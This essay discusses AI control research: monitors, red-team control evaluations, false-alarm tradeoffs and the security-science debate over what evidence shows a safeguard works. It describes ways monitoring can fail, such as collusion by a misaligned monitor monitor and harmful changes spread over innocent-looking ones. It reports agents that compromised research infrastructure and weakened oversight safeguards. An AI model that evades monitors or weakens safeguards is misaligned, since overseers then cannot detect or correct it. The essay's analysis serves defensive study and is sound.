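# What AI control research can learn from the debate over a science of security

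## What AI control research has to show

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it tries to. Researchers study safeguards that a company or government can apply, such as limits on what the system may access, monitoring of its actions, and human review of its work. A control protocol is the full set of safeguards and procedures under which an AI system works.

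AI control researchers have to design a protocol and also show that it is good enough. Showing this is hard because they must establish that an event will not happen even though a capable opponent may be working to bring it about. Computer security researchers have faced this difficulty for decades. They have repeatedly called for a "science of security", and they still disagree about whether they have one or could have one. Much of what they have learned about tests, proofs and measurement is relevant to what anyone can responsibly claim for AI control.

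### Control without good intentions

Alignment research instead aims to build systems that pursue the objectives their developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. It gives the example of an early chatbot that sent a user threats nobody had intended.

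*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but strong enough safeguards might also control a system that is not aligned at all. A footnote adds that whether safeguards are strong enough depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any could be strong enough for a highly capable one. A claim of control therefore always applies to systems up to some level of capability.

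In practice AI developers want both alignment and control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for two lines of defence: training is meant to produce an aligned model, and monitoring and access restrictions are meant to prevent severe harm if training has failed. The second line is attractive because it does not depend on reading a model's intentions. Shah and colleagues judged that the field was still far from being able to certify a model as safe by understanding its inner workings.

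The word "control" has looser uses too. Stuart Russell subtitled his 2019 book *Human Compatible* "AI and the Problem of Control", but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that he meant the problem of ensuring alignment. Other writers use "loss of control" to mean humanity losing its influence over the future. The comparison with computer security concerns only control in the narrow sense of safeguards that hold against the system they surround.

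### A company and its million code changes

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, work on its software. The agent makes one million code changes a month. A monitor scores each change and flags the suspicious ones. People review the flagged changes, and the rest are accepted without human review. The company wants to claim that harmful changes will almost never get through.

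As worded, the company's claim could be true only because the agent never attempts anything harmful. In that case, no harmful change would get through even without a monitor, and a year without incidents would look the same under an excellent protocol as under a worthless one. The company needs the conditional claim that very few harmful changes would get through if the agent were trying to slip them past the safeguards. Before anyone can assess that claim, the company has to specify several things that its original sentence leaves vague.

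The company has to specify the AI system, including the model, its version, and its tools and permissions. The same model poses a different risk once it can edit the monitor's code. The company also has to specify the harm it means, which could be a code change that exposes customer records to outsiders but presumably not slow or ugly code.

An argument for control also needs a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can do, and what counts as harm. Here the adversary is the agent, so the threat model should say whether the agent knows that a monitor exists, whether it has seen the monitor's past decisions, and whether it can spread one harmful alteration over twenty innocent-looking changes. The monitor may itself be an AI model, and Shah and colleagues insist that an argument for control has to hold up against the possibility of collusion, in which a misaligned monitor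 chooses not to report what it sees. A company that leaves out collusion has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that its monitor is trustworthy.

The safeguards in the example are the monitor, the reviewers, and what happens after they catch something. To test them, the company appoints a red team, which consists of people or AI systems assigned to attack a defence to find out how well it works. The red team retrains or instructs the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for harm, then observes how far the model gets. Shah and colleagues call this exercise a control evaluation.

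Finally, a claim about safety means little without some statement of how much the safety measures burden useful work, since a company could stop every harmful change by rejecting all million changes. That burden includes delays, reviewers' wages and good changes wrongly rejected.

### Detection and false alarms

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. The two usually rise together, because a monitor that flags changes on weaker evidence flags more of both kinds. The invented figures below show this tradeoff for the company, assuming that nearly all of its million changes are harmless and that each review takes ten minutes.

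| Monitor setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful changes missed, per 100 attempted | Harmless changes flagged per month | Review time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 0.1% | 40 | 1,000 | about 170 hours |
| Middling | 85% | 1% | 15 | 10,000 | about 1,700 hours |
| Strict | 97% | 5% | 3 | 50,000 | about 8,300 hours |

The lenient setting needs about one full-time reviewer, and the strict setting needs about fifty. The strict setting may still not be the safest, because a flagged change is stopped only if the reviewer recognises it as harmful. If the fifty reviewers have to sort through many false alarms and recognise 80% of the harmful changes they see, the whole protocol stops about 78 in 100. With the monitor on its middle setting, ten alert reviewers who recognise 95% would stop about 81 in 100. The company's claim depends on how many harmful changes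 the whole protocol stops, which can be low even when the monitor alone scores well.

Real companies already work at this scale. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes measures of how well it oversees its own agents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One system checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to people.

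Those figures don't give a detection rate. To calculate one, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions its agents took in all, including those no monitor noticed, and nobody knows that in ordinary operation. Anthropic came closer when it checked its automated code reviewer, also a version of Claude, against past incidents on claude.ai. *When AI builds itself* reports that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. Anthropic knew the total in this case because the bugs had already caused incidents. But it describes them as mistakes its engineers had missed, and a detection rate for mistakes is a doubtful guide to how often the reviewer would catch deliberately disguised changes.

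### What the company would need

Because the total number of harmful changes is unknown, a red team plants its own and counts how many the safeguards stop. This count supports the company's claim only when combined with two other kinds of evidence.

One thing control research has to show is what the agent could do if it tried. If the agent cannot write a change that works, does damage and still looks ordinary, the quality of the monitor hardly matters. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument and support it with capability tests. They thought it suited the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying. Ability also varies by task, so a general score is a poor substitute for a test of the particular harm. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its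 agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. Those rates are for work that researchers chose to hand over, and an agent trying its best at something nobody asked for could have a quite different success rate.

The test has to be hard enough. For the related problem of malicious human users, Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the defence, who are likely to overlook its weaknesses. Both recommendations apply to the company too. If its red team tries five hundred changes devised without examining the monitor, and the monitor catches them all, the company has learned only how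 the monitor handles those five hundred. An opponent who studies the defence and changes the attack in response may do much better.

The company also needs a reason to think that the result will hold in use. Its red team worked for some weeks with one version of the model, on a sample of projects and with a stand-in for real harm. The agent will keep making a million changes a month across all the company's projects, and a more capable model will probably replace it in a few months. Shah and colleagues deal with this partly by assuming that gradual growth in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in ability, so developers can keep testing and discover in time where their reasoning has gone wrong. The assumption seems reasonable, but if it failed between two tests, the company's evidence would be about a weaker model than the one it was using.

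### Why security is the nearest precedent

Most fields that make safety claims do not face an adversary. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes. An AI system that runs a power grid makes a mistake, for example, if it overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The researchers expect standard safety engineering practices, such as testing, to work about as well against mistakes as they do against human error, because mistakes are not aimed at a system's weak points. If a program fails on one input in a billion and inputs arrive more or less at random, its owner may reasonably accept the flaw. But an adversary who finds that input will use it every time. The owner therefore cannot infer much about the failure rate under attack from the failure rate in ordinary use.

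Computer security practitioners have always had to show that something will not happen even though an intelligent opponent wants it to. They have a long record of such claims, including many that failed. Control research has borrowed openly from their work. Shah and colleagues treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", the security term for someone inside an organisation who has legitimate access and may abuse it, and they adopt the same defences: narrow permissions, logs, audits and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

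Control research has also inherited a problem of evidence from security, where teams can count only the break-ins that somebody discovered. In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session set off an alert of the highest severity, a level meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them the work of OpenAI's own red teams. The absence of top-level alerts could mean either that nothing terrible happened or that something did and the monitor missed it. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is evidence that it can detect misconduct, but only the kind obvious enough for an employee to notice.

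### Agents inside AI companies in late 2026

AI developers now work much like the company with its million changes. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly all OpenAI staff use Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in October, but cautions that running time measures activity, not quality. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, bases that growth rate on the researchers' usage valued at list prices.

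Other developers report much the same. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. A company whose reviewers fall behind will be tempted to have its monitor flag less.

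Agents have also begun to act against the safeguards around them. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Neither event establishes that a system set out to do serious harm, but both make it harder to treat the adversary in a control claim as purely hypothetical. Between the two disclosures, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, it wrote, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It said it was still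 building towards that standard.

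## What people have meant by a science of security

"Science of security" means a body of knowledge or a method that would make computer security scientific. It is also the name of a group of government programmes that began in about 2008. Researchers wanted such a science before the programmes existed. In the 1980s they were already asking one another for written assumptions and evidence that bears on them, which is much of what OpenAI now wants before a training run continues. Some of the argument since then has been only about the word "science". The rest is about what counts as good evidence that a defence works, and anyone assessing a control protocol has to take a position on that.

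### Complaints from the 1980s onwards

In their 2017 survey, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found that the desire for a more scientific approach is as old as the field. Donald Good titled a September 1986 essay "The Foundations of Computer Security: We Need Some", and asked for clearer definitions, recognition of the limits of models, and precise security requirements for judging a finished system. In 1987 John McLean complained that the field shielded its inadequate foundations by appealing to assumptions "which everybody knows about", although people disagreed about what those assumptions were. He was challenging the Bell-LaPadula model, a foundational mathematical account of how a system keeps secrets. Some researchers thought the model captured what people meant by security, and others thought it was only a tool for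 exploring one possible meaning.

Roger Schell's 2001 essay supplied the most quoted insult, that the field was full of "pseudo-science and flying pigs". But Schell thought the science existed. He believed that thirty years of research had produced a rich stock of solutions and that practitioners had absorbed very little of it. Better foundations would have addressed Good's complaint, but addressing Schell's required the people who build systems to learn what researchers already knew.

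### The American programme and the JASON report

In 2008 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the National Science Foundation and the intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a workshop on whether a science of security was possible and what it might look like. The NSA later funded research groups called "lablets" at four universities, hosted regular meetings and, from 2013, awarded a prize for the best scientific paper. A 2011 federal research plan set a goal of developing, within ten years, "a body of laws" that applied in real-world settings.

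The Department of Defense took the question to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. In *Cyber Security*, the department's briefing to the group, King (2010) compared the field with alchemy. Alchemists had a testable goal, an established theory and methodical laboratory techniques, but they were wrong, although their work led towards chemistry. The comparison is a useful warning against judging a field by its equipment and procedures. King also noted that security researchers tended to give demonstrations where other scientists would run experiments, and that adversaries "actively and creatively seek to violate models and assumptions".

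JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) reprints the Department of Defense's formal request for the study. The department said it lacked the concepts and tools to "reliably predict or even measure cyber-security" and found it difficult to tell whether a given change had made its systems more or less secure. It asked whether cyber-security could or should be a science and, if not, what the field could still learn from scientific practice.

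JASON found that cyber-security has no intrinsic laws of nature like those of physics, chemistry or biology. The group called it an applied science that draws on the mathematics of computing. It thought many metrics could be useful, including those in intrusion detection systems, but they are based on past observations and so don't reflect attacks that nobody has yet seen. JASON concluded that nobody could definitively measure how secure an information system is in general operation.

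JASON was more hopeful about experiments. It saw every reason to think that ordinary experimental and theoretical inquiry applied to security, and it gave the highest priority to research protocols that would make experiments reproducible. It wanted researchers to describe the initial conditions, the types of threat they allowed and what their security goals meant. It observed that repeatability was not then a central criterion for publishing a result. When asked whether small, controlled experiments could scale up to the whole Internet, it said the question was premature because hardly anyone had organised the results of the small ones.

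Those three descriptions are close to what the company with a million code changes must supply before an outsider can interpret its red team's result. JASON's advice therefore applies to AI control with little change, and a developer can follow it before anyone discovers a law.

### Three senses of the word

"Science" can mean organised knowledge, meaning findings that people have collected, generalised and arranged for others to use. It can also mean a set of universal laws that yield strong, quantitative predictions, or a method of forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment. In AI control, a classification of the ways monitoring fails would be organised knowledge. A theorem about what any monitor can enforce would be a law, and a controlled comparison of two monitors would apply the method.

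A field can have one of these without the others. King's alchemists had method but no correct laws. Security researchers know a great deal about particular vulnerabilities, but these differ so much in their details that general advice to programmers often amounts to a few familiar precautions. Experiments are also difficult, because a realistic one may need a model of a creative opponent.

The three senses also explain why official documents from the same period could seem to contradict one another. JASON denied that security had laws of nature but recommended work on shared concepts and repeatable experiments. The federal plan that followed a year later, in 2011, promised laws.

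### The case for laws

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has made the most detailed case for laws. *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (Schneider, 2011) argues that a secure system has to withstand every attack, including those its defenders have never heard of. But defenders have limited resources and generally prepare for the attacks they know, so new kinds of attack are likely to succeed. Studying attacks one by one will not solve this problem, so Schneider wants general results that let designers predict the consequences of their choices.

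Schneider's laws would relate classes of attacks, defences and policies, where a policy defines what a system must and must not do. Under a typical law, any defence of a certain kind would enforce any policy of a certain kind against a whole class of attacks. If researchers choose the classes well, a new attack need not make the law obsolete. He compares the field to medicine, where basic research improves treatment even though new diseases appear and antibiotics lose their effect, and he does not promise absolute security.

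One of his own theorems, about reference monitors, shows what he has in mind. A reference monitor takes control whenever a program attempts certain operations, and can halt the program before the operation happens. Because its decision can depend only on the history of that one run, it can enforce only policies that rule out some identifiable bad event during a single run, which computer scientists call safety properties. In the IEEE interview *Fred Schneider on Building a Body of Cybersecurity Laws*, he recalled that the result had some surprising consequences. For example, monitoring could not enforce restrictions on the flow of information or guarantee that something desirable would happen.

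Suppose an AI agent may read a password but must not let it influence anything the agent publishes. A single run can't show whether the agent obeyed, because that depends on what it would have published if the password had been different. The designer could instead forbid the agent to publish anything after reading the password. A reference monitor can enforce this stricter rule, but it will also block harmless publications. Schneider's theorem lets the designer foresee this tradeoff before anyone builds or attacks the system. The theorem does not help with a monitor that estimates how suspicious an action looks, where the designer needs to know how often the estimate is wrong.

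The NSA developed a similar definition to guide research proposals, which Meushaw published in *What is Security Science?*. It defines security science as "a body of knowledge containing laws, axioms and provable theories" about some aspect of system security. This knowledge should apply beyond particular systems and attacks, and should show the limits of what is possible. The definition excludes a new security mechanism that nobody can compare objectively with others, and a new attack that does not lead to measurable improvements. It also excludes a new approach to detecting intrusions unless its inventors formally understand its limits or can compare it objectively with the alternatives. By that standard, a company's announcement that its monitor had caught every planted change would be useful information about the monitor but not yet part of a science.

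These exclusions are stricter than most calls for "more science", and they would have improved a good deal of research. The positive half of the definition is less helpful, because it describes the answers the NSA would like but gives researchers little idea how to find them. It also counts a theorem as science whether or not the theorem fits any real system. Schneider openly broadened the definition of science from knowledge gained by experiment to laws that accurately predict phenomena, so that it would include computer science. Herley and van Oorschot objected that a deduction cannot by itself establish anything about a real machine, because only observation can show whether the machine satisfies the deduction's assumptions.

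### The case for trying to be wrong

Cormac Herley, of Microsoft Research, and Paul van Oorschot, of Carleton University, thought the search for laws would probably be fruitless. They asked instead whether security researchers follow the practices common to other sciences. Scientists expect a theory to fit existing observations, to be refutable and to predict things nobody has seen yet. Herley and van Oorschot concluded that security research often neglects these standards. Researchers present mathematical results as facts about real systems, and they rely on claims that no observation could refute. They leave theories untested and assumptions unstated. When they collect data, they too often look for support for a belief instead of trying to refute it.

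Their best example is the rule that a password should mix capital letters, digits and special characters. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended it in the late 1970s after finding that people chose ordinary English words, and they assumed it would push people towards random-looking strings. They also recommended that computers store passwords only in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard to find out what people were choosing. Organisations put great effort into enforcing the rule for three decades, but hardly anyone tested it. Researchers eventually obtained suitable data, including Joseph Bonneau's anonymised set from 70 million Yahoo users, and found that such rules were not having the predicted effect.

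The people who enforced the rule acted understandably, because the assumption behind it was plausible, the evidence was hard to get, and nobody had said what finding would count against it. An AI developer could easily do the same with, say, a requirement that two people review every flagged change. Two reviewers sound safer than one, but without a comparison, the developer would not learn whether the second reviewer catches anything the first missed or whether each relies on the other.

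Herley and van Oorschot also examined work done under the "science of security" label and found no evidence that it followed scientific principles any better than other security research. They partly blamed vagueness, because when a call for more science rules nothing out, every researcher can regard their own work as the answer. They did not conclude that all of security should become a science, since much of it is engineering, and they described themselves as cautiously optimistic.

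### The reply that security is already a science

Within months, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) responded in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They agreed with many of Herley and van Oorschot's recommendations but thought the two had judged the field by an outdated philosophy, logical empiricism. Its proponents treated science as a system of logical statements tied to observations, and hoped to reduce the various sciences to a common set of first principles. It had lost most of its support by 1970. Philosophers who studied biology, neuroscience and the social sciences found productive fields that did not fit its description of science. On the blog Bentham's Gaze, Spring suggested that the usual complaints about security amount to saying that it is not physics. He and his colleagues addressed five of these complaints.

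Experiments in security are sometimes impossible, but that does not rule out a science of it, since meteorologists cannot produce hurricanes to order either. Spring and colleagues argue that a science needs structured observation, which includes case studies and natural experiments as well as controlled trials. Password research is again an example. Researchers interviewed people about their habits, studied 49 students in detail, analysed hundreds of thousands of leaked passwords and ran experiments with tools that rate a password's strength. Results from one method helped correct those from another. In one project, such a tool led people to choose better passwords in the laboratory but made no discernible difference in the field, where people were protecting an account of little value.

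Critics add that technology changes too quickly for experiments to be useful. Spring and colleagues reply that some experiments are also quick, such as an automated test of a malicious program that can give defenders, within 15 minutes, a list of addresses to block. This reply works when a result stays useful for longer than it took to obtain. It is weaker for a company whose red team needs several weeks to test an agent that the company will replace in a few months.

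One objection to calling security a science is that nobody can reproduce its results. The word "reproduce" covers at least eight different checks, from running the same test again to reaching the same conclusion by other means. Spring and colleagues point out that no science manages all of them at once, so it is unfair to demand that of security.

*There are no laws of nature.* They agree with JASON on this, but deny that a science needs such laws. Many philosophers now think that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, meaning the parts involved, what they do and how their organisation produces the result. One such explanation would be that a strict monitor raises so many false alarms that reviewers pay less attention. This can help a company predict where else the problem will arise and decide what to change, even though it isn't a universal law.

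*There is no common language.* JASON had ranked a common language among the most important things the field could acquire. Spring and colleagues answer that physics does not have one. Its theorists and experimentalists use different technical vocabularies and communicate through a partial shared language, in what the historian Peter Galison calls a "trading zone". Forcing everyone to use one vocabulary would sacrifice some of the benefits of specialisation. Spring and colleagues still want researchers to define their terms, which matters in AI control because "safe" has more than one meaning. For Schneider, a safety property rules out a bad event in a single run of a program, while an AI company that calls its model safe means something far broader. Both uses are legitimate, but a reader who confuses them will overestimate what has been proved about a monitor.

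*Security is just engineering.* Spring and colleagues answer this objection with a provisional division of labour. Engineers use models to build systems that meet certain goals, scientists produce knowledge that applies beyond the case in hand, and forensic investigators reconstruct particular past events. When a system fails, investigators find out why, scientists revise the general knowledge, and engineers build a better system. The same person may do all three, and none ranks below the others.

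The replies establish that none of these difficulties disqualifies security from being a science, but not that its findings are dependable. Spring and colleagues accept that conclusions in security are fragile, and they attribute much of the trouble to software that keeps changing, adversaries who respond and organisations with good reasons for secrecy. They want researchers to ask why the process produces unsatisfactory results instead of whether it is scientific.

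Their criticism of Herley and van Oorschot is partly fair. The 2017 survey relies heavily on Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and it calls refuting evidence definitive, which is too strong. A prediction can fail because the instruments or a background assumption are wrong, even if the theory is right. Herley and van Oorschot acknowledge this problem in an appendix, where they also cite the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would be unlikely to pass unless it were true. Requiring severe tests does not depend on logical empiricism, and it makes sense whether one is testing a law, a mechanism or a company's monitor.

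### Opponents who think

Dan Geer, then chief information security officer at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, doubted how closely security resembles other sciences. In *T.S. Kuhn Revisited*, a keynote address to security researchers, Geer (2015) emphasised that "we have sentient opponents", which he said physicists, chemists and economists do not. These opponents keep creating new puzzles for security researchers, whereas in other fields the number of puzzles generally shrinks as researchers solve them. Geer wondered whether a truth that does not last long enough for anyone to explore it fully is the kind of truth other scientists look for.

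Geer approached the question through Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that a field becomes a mature science when its members come to share a paradigm, a framework that defines which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. Geer was tempted to say of security, "Getting closer, but not yet." He had some direct evidence from judging the NSA's prize, where he reported that the judges held quite different views of what they were rewarding. Some cared most about the purpose of the work and some about reproducibility, while others hoped for a unifying theory or insisted on designed experiments.

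Herley and van Oorschot reject the idea that intelligent opponents exempt security from scientific standards. They point out that disease researchers study pathogens that evolve. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because bacteria become resistant through variation and selection, while a human attacker can read about a sound result and adapt to it, making it obsolete. An AI agent with access to its developer's documents might be able to do the same.

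That is a reason to be careful about how far a result extends, but the test is still necessary. Geer himself acknowledged that the deeper difficulty might be the overall pace of change, and that opponents are only the part that changes fastest.

### Evidence for decisions

The British approach was more practical. The UK set up its Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security (RISCS) in 2012, with money from a research council, a government department and the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to the mission statement that Spring and colleagues quote, RISCS wanted to move security from established practice to an evidence base, "the same way it happened in medicine". It would collect evidence about how much a given measure reduces risk and what it costs, including continuing losses in productivity, so that organisations could weigh the two.

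This avoids the quarrel over definitions almost entirely. It also recognises that a defence may work and still not be worth having, which a search for laws can easily miss. Geer, who trained as a biostatistician and worked in medicine for fifteen years, made a related point. Doctors say that a further test makes "no therapeutic difference" if the treatment would be the same whatever the result. The company with the million code changes could apply that to its own research. If it would use the middle setting of its monitor whether the detection rate was 85% or 88%, it should spend its red team's time on something else.

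The weakness of this approach is that people can want evidence without knowing how to recognise good evidence. Spring and colleagues thought that RISCS was doing scientific work but that its statement offered little advice on gathering and evaluating results. Medicine took a long time to develop its own rules for this, and its trials do not usually study an adversary that is trying to influence the outcome.

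### Which disagreements are real

Several of these disputes disappear once the terms are defined. JASON denies that security has laws of nature, and Schneider claims to have proved some laws, but the two positions are compatible because his laws are theorems about mechanisms that people have designed. The disagreement over whether security "is" a science is also largely about wording. Herley and van Oorschot describe a field that falls short of good scientific practice, while Spring and colleagues describe a scientific field with unsatisfactory results. A research funder could accept both descriptions, and could support the same projects whichever one it used.

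Other differences would change what people do. In the earlier example, the company's red team planted five hundred changes and the monitor caught them all. Schneider would want to know which class of attacks the five hundred represent and whether anything general follows for that class. Herley and van Oorschot would ask what result would have made the company withdraw its claim, and how hard the red team tried to obtain it. Spring and colleagues would look for the reason the monitor succeeded, since without one nobody can say where else it will succeed. Geer would presumably ask what the attackers knew. Someone from RISCS might ask what the company would have done differently if the monitor had caught only 450, and what the reviewers cost.

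A company cannot pursue all of these equally. For AI control in its present state, Herley and van Oorschot's question seems best to start with. It takes little effort, because the company can answer it before running the test, and without an answer the company has little basis for pursuing the others. Explaining why the monitor succeeded comes next, because agents change too quickly for a success rate alone to stay informative. General laws would be more useful than either, but few exist, and developers are making decisions about agents now.

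JASON thought that progress depended on a shared vocabulary, while Spring and colleagues considered a single language both unattainable and undesirable. For AI control, the practical answer lies between these positions. Researchers who want to compare two control protocols need to agree on what counts as a harmful action and a false alarm in that comparison, but they do not need one set of terms for the whole of AI safety.

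### The programmes and the debate since 2017

The American programme has lasted. Its website, where NSA (2010) posted an early presentation of its views, carries a 2026 copyright notice and still lists lablets, newer "virtual institutes", a paper competition and an annual symposium. Finding laws is still a stated aim. The Science of Security Virtual Organization, which runs the site, repeats the definition about laws, axioms and provable theories in its statement of goals. NSA is more guarded in *Science of Security*, a description of its own research, where it does not assume that a single body of knowledge covering every aspect of security will succeed and sees no assured path to one.

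The federal plan allowed ten years to develop a body of laws, and that period ended in 2021. A former NSA research director had already warned in the agency's magazine, The Next Wave, that progress would be "unpredictable, uneven, and slower than we want". Herley and van Oorschot thought that the programme's early claims of success rested on little evidence. The programme's survival is also weak evidence that it has worked, because a programme can keep its symposium and its prize without making anyone's systems safer.

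Password policy is a better example of what more scientific research can achieve. In *Science of Security*, a lecture on the survey's findings, Van Oorschot (2018) pointed to the guidelines that the US standards agency NIST had revised in June 2017. NIST dropped the reasoning behind its old estimates of password strength and began to discourage both complicated composition rules and routine forced changes. Researchers had tested a familiar safeguard, found that it did not do what people assumed, and persuaded NIST to change its advice. The change came almost forty years after the original recommendation, and for most of that time there were no measurements that would have exposed the mistake.

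## Which claims about safeguards evidence can refute

The rule that passwords must mix letters, digits and symbols lasted almost forty years, partly because researchers had little data. The deeper reason, which Herley (2016) identified in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, was that people defended such rules as necessary for security, and no observation could refute that claim.

A claim is falsifiable if somebody can say in advance what observation would refute it. "Passwords of this kind are safe from guessing" is falsifiable, because one guessed password would refute it. No observation could refute the claim that passwords of any other kind are not secure. AI developers make both kinds of claim about their safeguards, and evidence can refute only the first kind.

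### Why nobody can refute "you need this safeguard"

Herley begins by observing that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but a system without break-ins may still have a weakness that nobody has found. Being secure means avoiding harm at any time in the future, so no period without a break-in can prove a system secure. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That does not prove the password secure, and it does not refute a prediction that an attacker would guess it, because that could still happen.

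To refute a claim that something is necessary, he argues next, someone must show a case that succeeds without it. Baking a good cake without eggs refutes the claim that a cake needs them. Refuting the claim that a secure password needs a special character would take a secure password without one. But nobody can observe that a password is secure, so nobody can produce the counterexample.

To put the same reasoning in terms of sets, let S be the set of secure systems and X the set of systems with a certain safeguard. The claim that the safeguard is sufficient means that X lies inside S. A system that has the safeguard and suffers a break-in refutes this claim, and such systems turn up all the time. The claim that the safeguard is necessary means that S lies inside X. Refuting this claim requires a secure system without the safeguard, and nobody can identify a secure system.

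A standards body could define a secure password as one that withstands 100 trillion guesses. Anyone could then check which passwords qualify, but the claim that a secure password must withstand 100 trillion guesses would only repeat the definition. As Herley and van Oorschot describe the dilemma, such a claim is unfalsifiable if "secure" refers to future harm, and circular if it refers to a formal property. They give the example of a 128-bit encryption key, which is by definition more secure than a 64-bit key if "more secure" means "longer". The extra length gives no protection against an attacker who steals the key.

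Defining a secure system as one in which harm *cannot* happen does not help either, because nobody can observe that something is impossible. Herley points out that a successful attack exposes a threat model's mistaken assumption about what attackers cannot do, but no observation exposes a mistaken assumption about what they can do. If a company assumes its AI agent can disguise harmful code, the agent's failure to do so in a test does not refute the assumption, because the agent might have done better with different instructions or might not have tried.

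### How safeguards accumulate

If these steps are right, a new attack, or even speculation about one, can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation could justify removing one. So if people ever adopt useless safeguards, these will accumulate.

Herley also describes how a sensible measure becomes an impossible demand when people treat it as necessary. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a break-in at one from spreading to the others. But if this is required, a person with 100 accounts, each with a random 40-bit password, has to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. Untestable claims are also hard to rank. In a survey, 231 security experts differed widely over which advice for ordinary users mattered most.

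The wasted effort is tolerable if it happens once, as when engineers analyse and install an encryption method more elaborate than they needed. It is worse if it recurs every day. The company with the million code changes might add a second reviewer after one scare, a waiting period after another, and an additional monitor after a third. Even if each addition seems prudent, a useless safeguard can weaken the whole protocol, because extra alarms can make reviewers less alert.

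The ratchet has some merit when the possible harm is catastrophic. Herley himself accepts that for very high-value targets, neglecting any defence might be an unacceptable risk. An AI developer could reasonably keep a safeguard that nobody has been able to test if it imposes little burden. The developer should then call the safeguard a precaution, state the burden it imposes, and not count it as evidence that the protocol works.

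### How well the premises hold

Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. That is reasonable for an emptied bank account but less so for a subtle flaw that an AI agent has slipped into a program, which might go unnoticed for years. So in ordinary use, even the claim that a control protocol is sufficient is harder to refute than Herley's examples suggest. A red team avoids this difficulty because it knows which harmful changes it planted.

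Herley's premise that nobody can observe security depends on an open-ended future, but evidence can refute a claim with a deadline. For example, a manager might predict that without a second reviewer, a harmful change will reach customers by the end of June. If the company goes without that reviewer and no harmful change reaches customers by then, the prediction was wrong. Herley notes this exception but makes little use of it, since people want to protect their assets indefinitely. Deadlines suit AI control better, because a company may use a particular model for only a few months. Still, a failed prediction doesn't show that the second reviewer is unnecessary, since the agent may not have attempted anything.

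The premise most open to dispute is that only a counterexample can count against a claim of necessity. Spring and colleagues, replying to Herley and van Oorschot, argue that refutation is the wrong standard. Useful statements in biology and sociology often describe how a mechanism generally works, and one contrary case does not overturn them. Popper also said little about how to design a reliable observation, which they consider a more important problem. And some security questions, such as who should have access to a file, are policy decisions that nobody could refute. Spring and colleagues would ask instead whether people have good evidence for their generalisations and good reasons for applying existing knowledge to a new case.

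This objection narrows Herley's conclusion but does not defeat it. He says we need not decide whether falsifiability separates science from non-science. His complaint is that, in practice, people who rely on a claim that nothing could contradict will not find out if they are wrong. A biologist who studies mechanisms can share that concern. But Spring and colleagues are right that evidence can weaken a claim without contradicting it. Suppose a safeguard is meant to work in a certain way and researchers find that it doesn't. Their finding does not logically contradict the claim that the safeguard is necessary, but few people will go on believing that claim.

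A weaker claim, that a measure *improves* security, is easier to support than to refute. An organisation could compare people who use the measure with people who don't. If those who use it suffer less harm, the claim has good support. If the groups fare the same, defenders of the measure have three replies, and Herley thinks each can be legitimate. The measure may be a backup, like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for the time being. Or the harm may be so rare that the study was too small to detect a difference.

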